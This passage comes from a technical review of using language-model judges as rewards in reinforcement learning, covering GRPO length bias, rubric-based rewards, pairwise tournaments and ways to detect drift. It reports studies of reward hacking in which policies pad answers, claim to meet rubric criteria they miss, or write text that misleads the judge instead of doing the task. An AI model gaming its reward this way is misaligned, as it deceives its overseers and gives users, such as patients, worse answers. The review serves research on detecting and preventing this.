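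The experimental evidence is mixed, and little of it involves judges. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. In runs that were otherwise identical, dividing by the group's standard deviation made the probabilities steadily worse and too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often. *Many Right Answers* tried a compromise, dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. This kept training stable where dividing by group had diverged, but dividing by group gave better results in a smaller model.

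Small groups also cause GRPO to underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones, in groups whose rewards are not all equal. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the size of this error but doesn't eliminate it.

### Longer answers from an unbiased reward

Answers can also grow longer because of GRPO's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, even when the reward has no length bias. The original loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so every token receives the answer's advantage divided by its length. If an answer has an advantage of −1, training discourages each token with a strength of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 when it has 400. The loss therefore favours long answers among those with negative advantages and short answers among those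 with positive advantages.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a program that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so judge bias can't explain the results. With standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept writing longer answers even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. These changes stopped the continued growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. Answers still grew while the reward was rising, so some of the extra length may have been useful reasoning. All five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined had the same division by length.

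Liu, Xu and colleagues also saw answers grow under GRPO with automatically checked rewards. Before training, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 5,727 tokens and its average accuracy was 40.5%. Training on one set of problems raised these figures to 6,936 tokens and 55.8%. Training on another set lengthened answers more, to 8,228 tokens, but raised accuracy less, to 53.6%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the growth in length came from the loss and how much from more thorough reasoning.

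When a judge scores the answers, the loss can make them longer even if they are all good, because some answers in a group always score below its average unless all the scores are equal. A developer whose policy is writing longer answers can test for this by repeating the training with each answer's loss divided by a constant instead of by the answer's length. Removing only the standard deviation, as Ichihara and colleagues did in their version of Dr. GRPO, isn't enough for this test. If the growth stops, the loss was the likely cause. If it continues, the judge may be rewarding padding or the answers may be gaining useful content, and testing the judge on padded answers can help to tell which.

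## What models learn when a judge's score is the reward

A policy trained on a judge's score nearly always scores higher with that judge after training. The rise can come from better answers or from reward hacking, in which the reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. A 2023 study showed how much of a reward gain can come from answer length.

### Length in early training from human feedback

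In 2023, developers usually trained a reward model on pairs of answers with a known preference, then used PPO to train the policy on that model's rewards. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this with 7B Llama models and split the gain in reward into two parts. The first was the rise in reward among answers of similar length, which they measured within bins 20 tokens wide. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

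Suppose short answers average a reward of 5 and long ones 7, and 20% of the answers are long. After training, the averages are 5.2 and 7.2, and 80% of the answers are long. The overall average has risen by 1.4, from 5.4 to 6.8, but answers of the same length have gained only 0.2, so about 14% of the gain is unrelated to length.

For the win rates in the table, language models compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

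| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the last column. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than the ones from length-only training, so the formula evidently improved something besides length.

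These reward models learned from about 20,000 to 100,000 pairs and had no written criteria, so the percentages don't apply to a modern judge with a rubric, though the concern still does. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists three ways in which policies exploit rubrics: verbosity, sacrificing one criterion for another, and repeating the rubric's keywords. It also cites technical reports suggesting that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

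### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

The most detailed study of rubric rewards is Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect the reward.

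Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both subjects while the reference score levelled off. In medicine the reference score went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, and was 0.36 at step 450. HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar pattern:

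| Training judge | HealthBench, start | Highest | Step 450 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

By these rubric scores, training against the weak judge improved the policy at first, but the improvement stopped while the weak judge's score was still rising. A measure based on the policy's token probabilities, described in a later section on detecting drift, stopped improving at about the same time as the reference score.

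Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With the weak medical judge, the increase was nearly the same for 14B and 32B policies as for the 7B policy.

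Some rejected credits come from a judge's random errors rather than from hacking, and these errors account for a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving. The widening gap between the training score and the reference score is stronger evidence of hacking. Some of the strong judge's rejected credits may even have been correct, because it matched medical and science experts about as well as the reference judges did on answers those experts had graded.

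The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion for the ice question requires an answer to say that freezing water forms an open lattice of molecules and that this makes ice less dense. A judge might credit an answer that states only one of these points (36% of mistakes), infer an explanation that the answer never states (35%), or accept a related but different claim, such as one about trapped air (29%). The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

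### What a rubric leaves out

A stronger judge helps, but it can't fully make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the base model, which is the same model before that training. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those the judges preferred the trained model with the rubric but the base model without it.

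The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

For the medical policy trained with the weak judge, the overall rating fell by more than twice as much.

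The judges for these ratings were prompted to consider conciseness and relevance specifically, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A prompt that was neutral about length might have produced a smaller majority for the base model.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with the lowest rating for five or more. An answer three times as long can therefore lose points even if each of its claims is as reliable as before. This seems to be roughly what happened across stages of training. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, but answers that met more of the criteria for included content contained more false claims, so a patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more of them.

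Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those rewarding inclusion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those rewarding accuracy or absence. Safety disclaimers gained the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

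This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it directly by training a policy on rubrics with more weight on accuracy and brevity. They also ran each setting only once, so the effect sizes could differ in another run.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench's prompts. Judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Answers to these prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the other medical prompts, which is a more likely reason for the smaller effects than HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with those rubrics, which are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight rewarding inclusion. But the policy never trained on them, and the judges that gave these ratings didn't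 use them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine and tested possible causes by changing the training. Averaged over three training runs, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

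The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missing decision with easy points elsewhere. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

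They then grouped the same criteria so that a group earned points only when an answer met every criterion in it. Training on this reward recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Only the way of adding up the verdicts had changed, so this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it leaves about two thirds of the loss unexplained.

Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed the physicians' score. But the trained answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, so they would still be more than twice as long after the cut. The result therefore doesn't show that length is harmless, though it does show that trimming doesn't fix an answer that lacks the right decision.

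### Adding a known bias to the reward

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first grades the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. The second checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus:

reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

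The policy, Qwen3-4B, received only the total, but Wang and colleagues could track the two parts separately. They tested four features: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid format. They didn't test length. Each feature was tested on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, which made eight runs.

In six runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the bonus had created a clear gap between the two rewards and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They calculated this step with 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

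| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The format onset is the least certain, since other thresholds put it as late as step 443.

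The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the clean reward initially pushes against it and the policy takes longer to discover the bonus. Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. With three runs per dataset, both datasets would show this order by chance one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive.

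Reducing the bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. For the HealthBench word preference, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. A correction that removes only part of a judge's bias may likewise only delay hacking, although even the smallest of these bonuses is large compared with most biases measured in judges.

No hacking appeared when the bonus rewarded tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover them in time, but they didn't extend the two runs to see whether hacking would start later. Their explanation fits how GRPO works, because a bonus that no answer in a group receives leaves the advantages unchanged.

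Length differs from all four features because almost every group contains both longer and shorter answers, so the policy can discover a length bias without producing anything unusual. If longer answers also tend to be better early in training, the CHERRL pattern suggests that a policy would exploit this bias early. A run with an added length bonus could test this inference.

The added biases also affected performance on benchmarks:

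| Training reward | HealthBench, trained on HealthBench | IFBench, trained on VerInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With bonus for words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With bonus for tone | 43.2 | no hacking |
| With bonus for format | no hacking | 27.3 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions precisely. Every hacked model did worse than the model trained on the clean reward, but two still beat the original model on HealthBench. A developer who compared them only with the original would conclude that training had worked.

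The clean reward is also a judge's score and can have its own biases. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean reward by an average of 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning in a controlled setting. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Scale AI's study, as the definition of quality. They used its scores from 0 to 9 to train smaller Qwen3 judges of both kinds, and these judges supplied the reward for three policies. GPT-OSS-120B then acted as the reference judge.

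When the judge didn't reason, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Neither did rubrics written by the reference judge or a penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward was the probability-weighted mean score, which has little noise and few ties, but using this format didn't prevent the fall either.

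A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how policies trained with it would perform. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86), and its agreement was 0.90 with rubrics. Yet only the policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference judge.

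That improvement was misleading. One policy's score rose slowly for most of the run and then shot up. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its late answers and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score. They changed the judge's prompt several times but could not prevent this. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training and compared answers in pairs. The policy, an 8B Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of several much stronger models, and 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts.

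The reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the written reasoning, the policies again scored well only with the judge they were trained against. One explanation is that judges trained on the reasoning inherited the reference judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other. This can't fully explain the result, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1. Until someone has read the answers, a rising score from the reference judge is therefore weak evidence that they have improved, especially when the judge that supplies the reward was trained on the reference judge's output.

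### Why a rising reward has several explanations

Suppose a policy's average score on questions like the one about ice rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Its answers may now announce that they explain why water expands without doing so, and the judge gives them the points anyway. They may meet every criterion but bury the explanation among 15 paragraphs, some of them wrong, because the rubric has no criterion for brevity or general accuracy. Or they may now explain the lattice clearly. The reward curve looks the same in all three cases, but other comparisons can separate them:

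| Cause | Score from a strong judge with the same rubric | Comparison with the old answers, without the rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge misapplies the rubric | Rises less, or falls | No clear preference, or the old answers win |
| The rubric omits brevity and accuracy | Rises | The old answers win |
| The answers are better | Rises | The new answers win |

A policy can earn a large part of its score by claiming to satisfy the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly made this claim even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. When a language model regraded answers with instructions to quote supporting text for each criterion, their mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of this drop may be due to the stricter instructions, which can also lower the scores of honest answers. Regrading answers from the start of training in the same way would show how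 much.

The causes can occur together. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rubric omitted what mattered, and a judge from the same family as the training judge became too lenient. It passed answers that the reference judge failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, compared with about a quarter before training.

Rubric rewards can also produce real improvements. In the same paper's writing tasks, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy's answers almost every time, and in dialogue they did so in about 76% and 55% of comparisons. These preferences weren't checked by people, but they show that the medical result isn't inevitable.

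Answers can grow longer during training for several reasons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates many errors in the reward, so a cheap judge can be sufficient. Average answer length grew from about 1,900 tokens on its legal tasks and 2,400 on its financial tasks to about 4,900 on both, whichever judge supplied the reward. The paper acknowledges that the growth could be useful elaboration, verbosity or exploitation of the reward. The loss function may also have contributed, as it can in GRPO. Grading the same answers with a stronger judge and comparing them without a rubric would narrow down the explanation.

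In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent reference judge's score rose, peaked and then declined while the training score kept climbing. Constant harshness in the reference judge wouldn't explain the decline, because it would lower the whole curve by the same amount. However, the paper notes that this reasoning fails if the reference judge's errors change along with the policy. A judge that dislikes long answers could produce the same decline as answers grow longer, even if they are also getting better.

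Comparisons without a rubric also depend on the judge. When judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the science policy with the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. At least one of these judges must be wrong about many of the answers, and scientists would have to check the answers to find out which.

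## Comparing answers with each other instead of scoring them separately

Comparisons can be used to check a trained policy, as in the medical experiments, or to supply the reward for training it. Suppose two answers to the ice question both state that water expands as it freezes and that ice is less dense, but only one explains why. A judge that grades them separately may give both an 8, since neither contains a mistake. When the judge sees them together, the missing explanation is easier to notice.

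A comparison can also cancel some of the noise. A judge that reasons before scoring may read the instructions strictly in one run and leniently in the next. A strict run lowers only one answer's score when the judge grades the answers separately, but lowers both when it compares them. The ice judge's typical noise is 0.62 points, so the difference between two separate scores has a standard deviation of 0.87 points. If strictness causes half the noise variance and a comparison removes that half, the standard deviation falls to 0.62 points.

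### From comparisons to rewards

GRPO needs a number for each answer, but a comparison only shows which of two answers is better. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore picks one answer from the group at random as a reference and compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If the reference is the third best of eight answers, training discourages the fourth best as strongly as the worst.

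A round robin compares every pair and rewards each answer by the share of its opponents that it beats. This gives a full ranking, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. *ArenaRL*, in which Zhang and colleagues diagnosed discriminative collapse, proposes a seeded single-elimination tournament as a cheaper substitute. For a group of eight, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one answer at temperature 0, called the anchor, and samples seven more at a higher temperature such as 0.8.
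2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor and scores both answers. It does this in both orders and adds up the scores. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven comparisons.
3. These scores determine the seeds, from 1 (best) to 8.
4. Seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5. Winners advance until one answer is left. The bracket keeps seeds 1 and 2 apart until the final.
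5. Answers that go out in a later round rank higher. The scores from all their comparisons order the answers that go out in the same round.
6. The ranks, counted from 0 for the winner, become rewards, and GRPO standardizes them as usual.

For a group of N answers, the reward is

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Suppose seed 6 upsets seed 3 in the first round, and seed 2 beats seed 1 in the final:

| Answer | Goes out in | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
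| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 2 | – | 0 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| Seed 1 | Final | 1 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| Seed 4 | Semi-final | 2 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| Seed 6 | Semi-final | 3 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| Seed 3 | First round | 4 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Seed 5 | First round | 5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| Seed 7 | First round | 6 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| Seed 8 | First round | 7 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

If seed 3 loses one match, it drops two places and its advantage becomes negative. Seeding makes such drops rarer, because in a random draw the two best answers could meet in the first round.

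The seeding and the bracket each take N − 1 comparisons, so the total grows in proportion to the group:

| Group size | Single reference or anchor | Seeded tournament | Round robin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 30 | 120 |
| 64 | 63 | 126 | 2,016 |

Judging both orders doubles the number of judge calls in every column.

### Does the tournament match a full round robin?

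Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen3 model to plan trips with search and navigation tools, testing five ways of ranking outputs in groups of eight. Two judges compared each trained model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline on 250 test requests. The win rates exclude ties and are averaged over five kinds of task.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
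| None (supervised training only) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament did about as well as the round robin while using half as many comparisons. But with 250 requests, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 3 points, even before counting variation between training runs, so the experiment can't distinguish the seeded tournament from either the round robin or double elimination. It also compares the trained models, not the rankings, and two methods may rank the same eight answers differently yet train equally good models.

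### How much of the gain comes from comparing?

In the headline result, which uses groups of 16, the tournament reached a mean win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. Increasing the group size from eight to 16 raised the tournament's win rate by 9 points.

The tournament judge read the whole working process, including the reasoning and tool calls, and its travel prompt gave that process 60% of the total score. GRPO's judge saw only the final answer. The test graded both process and answer, so it partly measured something that only the tournament had rewarded. One of the two test judges, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied the training reward. The test judges' verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the judge.

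Later experiments from the same group help separate the effect of the format from that of the extra information. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two methods that compare only final answers: the random-reference method from *Writing-Zero*, and Pref-GRPO, which runs a round robin. The tournament row below comes from the original paper. "Finished" is the share of research tasks that ended in a valid report.

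| Method | What the judge saw | Travel planning | Deep research | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | Answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Random reference | Answers | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Round robin | Answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| Seeded tournament | Answers and process | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

On travel planning, comparing only final answers closed 16 points of the 25-point gap between GRPO and the tournament, which is good evidence that the comparison format itself helps. The other 9 or 10 points may come from access to the process.

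The deep-research win rates need more care because they count only finished reports. GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports from 100 test tasks. Counting unfinished tasks as losses gives about 64% for the tournament and 4% for GRPO. This widens the gap, but much of it then reflects whether the model finished at all. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to research sessions that exceeded the model's context window. GRPO made this worse, reducing the share of tasks that ended in a valid report from 32% before reinforcement learning to 17%. Access to the process can't be the main reason for the tournament's 99% completion rate, because the methods that compared only answers also finished most tasks.

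The comparison methods also used more computation. According to the *ArenaFlow* paper, the judge processed 0.29 million tokens for GRPO, 1.52 million for the tournament and 3.87 million for the round robin. With as many tokens as the tournament used, GRPO could have graded every answer about five times, which would have cut the noise by more than half. A finer scoring format might also have made GRPO a stronger baseline.

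On public writing benchmarks, where the tournament judge based 40% of the score on the model's thinking, the tournament method averaged 80.3 and GRPO averaged 73.6. None of these results adjusts for length. However, the writing judge is told to severely penalize answers that keep repeating themselves, which covers the crudest kind of padding.

In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang and colleagues add two things to the tournament. The judge also marks the steps that decided each match, and those steps get up to twice the normal advantage in answers that rank above average. The model also reuses strategies stored from winning answers in later attempts. When both methods started without supervised training, *ArenaFlow* had a mean win rate of 55.4% on travel planning, against 35.9% for the plain tournament. Its win rate fell to 41.2% without the strategy memory, so the gain comes mostly from reusing strategies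 and partly from finer rewards.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues describe how models trained on scalar rewards append long explanations of how well they have met the request. They report that their own method resisted reward hacking better than GRPO with a scalar reward. But they changed the reward model, the format and the training algorithm together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

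### What a rank leaves out

A ranking discards the size of the differences between answers. In the example from the section on reinforcement learning, seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81. GRPO gives the top answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A tournament gives the top answer only +1.53, which is an improvement if the gap is noise. But it also spreads the seven equal answers from +1.09 to −1.53, so training reinforces some of them and discourages others even though they scored the same.

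Pointwise scoring can leave equal answers tied, but the *ArenaRL* tournament must advance one of them. When a first-round match is tied, the published algorithm advances the lower seed.

Ranking doesn't remove a preference for length either. In the earlier example of similar answers graded without noise, the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with length and 0.45 with quality. In a large group, replacing normally distributed scores with ranks multiplies both correlations by about 0.98, giving 0.87 and 0.44. Comparisons may help a great deal with noise, but the longest answer tends to win the tournament if the judge prefers long answers.

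### Are comparisons more easily swayed?

A comparison can even strengthen such a preference, because seeing two answers together makes a difference in tone or length as visible as a difference in content. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues that tested wordier answers, an assertive rewrite of the losing answer reversed 35.5% of pairwise preferences but only 9.0% of preferences based on separate scores. A flattering rewrite reversed 34.9% and 9.7% respectively, and the rates for wordiness were almost the same.

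They also built pairs of equal quality, in which both answers followed every formatting instruction but one was more assertive, wordy or flattering. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only the instructions.

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would also never reverse a preference, so stable scores don't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this objection by testing answers that broke one, two or all three of their formatting instructions. Without the assertive tone, judges identified the better answer in both the pairwise and pointwise formats. When the worse answer became assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially for answers that broke only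 one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy held steady.

That is strong evidence for these judges and this task, but the task suits separate scoring. A judge can check whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another answer, but it may need to see two workable travel plans together to tell which is better. The judges were also open-weight models from 2024, and the effect can run in a different direction with other judges. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding in comparisons.

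### Order effects and cycles

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which they appear can affect its judgment, a source of error that separate scoring doesn't have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Jia and colleagues used to prepare training examples for their judge, scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time, although the better answer came first in exactly half the cases. They kept only the pairs that it judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000.

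The problem is worst for answers of similar quality, such as those in a training group. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. The six answers came from different models in one version and from a single model in the other. The table gives the percentage of pairs that received conflicting verdicts in the two orders.

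| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5 | 33.2 |

These figures include sampling noise as well as order effects, since the models ran at their default temperatures. The human row also includes disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders.

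A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can satisfy all three verdicts. The same study judged 15 pairs per question in both orders and counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and answers from one model, the average was 4.08. The two verdicts conflicted for 25% of pairs, and each conflict requires at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 changes per question. Cycles and other contradictions add only about 0.3. Most of the inconsistency comes from individual pairs, where judging both orders can reveal it.

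An elimination bracket hides cycles because it skips most of the comparisons that would reveal them. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which of the three ranks highest depends on their places in the bracket.

*TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, found that most contradictions involved ties. The judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Contradictions appeared in 7.2% of the sets of four answers judged by Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7% of those judged by GPT-4o. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the judge may notice only the larger gap between A and C.

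The standard procedure also produces many of these ties, since it records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities from both orders and choose the most likely outcome. Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 10%, and in the reverse order gives A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10%. The two verdicts conflict, but the sums are 95, 85 and 20, so A wins. This reduced the contradictions to 1.9% for Llama and 2.8% for GPT-4o. Agreement with human-checked preferences rose by only 1 to 3 points for these two judges, so much of the improvement is in consistency rather than accuracy.

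*ArenaRL* also adds each answer's scores from both orders in which the judge sees the pair. If the judge gives whichever answer comes first an extra half point, each answer receives it once, so it cancels. Adding the scores doesn't cancel random noise or a bonus for length, which the longer answer receives both times.

Setting the criteria in advance also helps. When judges wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers, the share of conflicting verdicts fell by 16%, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Without a fixed rubric, a judge may prefer the more detailed answer in one pair and the briefer answer in the next.

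The same judge's scores and comparisons often disagree. When both answers came from the same model, the one with the higher average score won the comparison in only 20% to 42% of pairs, depending on the judge. When the answers came from different models, the range was 46% to 78%. Tied scores probably explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement alone doesn't show which format is right.

### When to compare and when to score

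Comparisons are most useful when the answers in a group are all good and their separate scores are nearly tied, but people can still tell which is better. Travel plans and stories are plausible cases. The developer should have the budget to judge each pair in both orders, and the judge should pass the padding test in the pairwise format. For groups of more than about eight answers, a seeded tournament is a reasonable substitute for a round robin.

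Separate scores work better when the standard is explicit, as with a rubric of facts or formatting rules, or when many answers are equally good. They are also necessary for tracking progress, because the average reward from a ranking is 0.5 in every group, however good the answers are. The reward curve of a policy trained on ranks is therefore flat.

When neither case clearly applies, a developer can test both formats on groups of answers saved from the policy. Within the same token budget for each format, the judge should score each answer several times and run each comparison in both orders. The developer should then check the results against people's rankings of the same answers. Padding one answer in each group shows how many places it gains from extra length under each format.

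## Preventing and detecting drift towards length and style during training

Better answers, longer answers and answers that fool the judge can all raise the reward, so a developer needs evidence from outside the reward curve. It also helps to decide in advance what that evidence would have to look like to end the run, because a developer who sets the rule after seeing the curve can usually find a reason to continue. A workable order is:

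1. Run the repeat-grading, padding and style tests on both the training judge and the reference judge, using answers from the starting policy.
2. Add criteria for accuracy and brevity to the rubric, and check on a few edited answers that the judge applies them.
3. Set a length budget for each type of prompt, such as the length that 90% of well-rated answers stay under.
4. Choose safeguards for the training itself, and write down the stopping rule.
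5. Every 20 to 50 steps, log the median answer length, the share of answers with headings, lists or claims about their own quality, the spread of rewards within groups, and the reference judge's score on prompts kept out of training.
6. When the rule triggers, stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, and have people compare its answers with later ones.

### Criteria for brevity and accuracy

A rubric that only rewards including things gives a policy no reason to leave anything out. Negative criteria, which describe what an answer should avoid, can balance this. Mahmoud and colleagues give a reward formula that handles both kinds:

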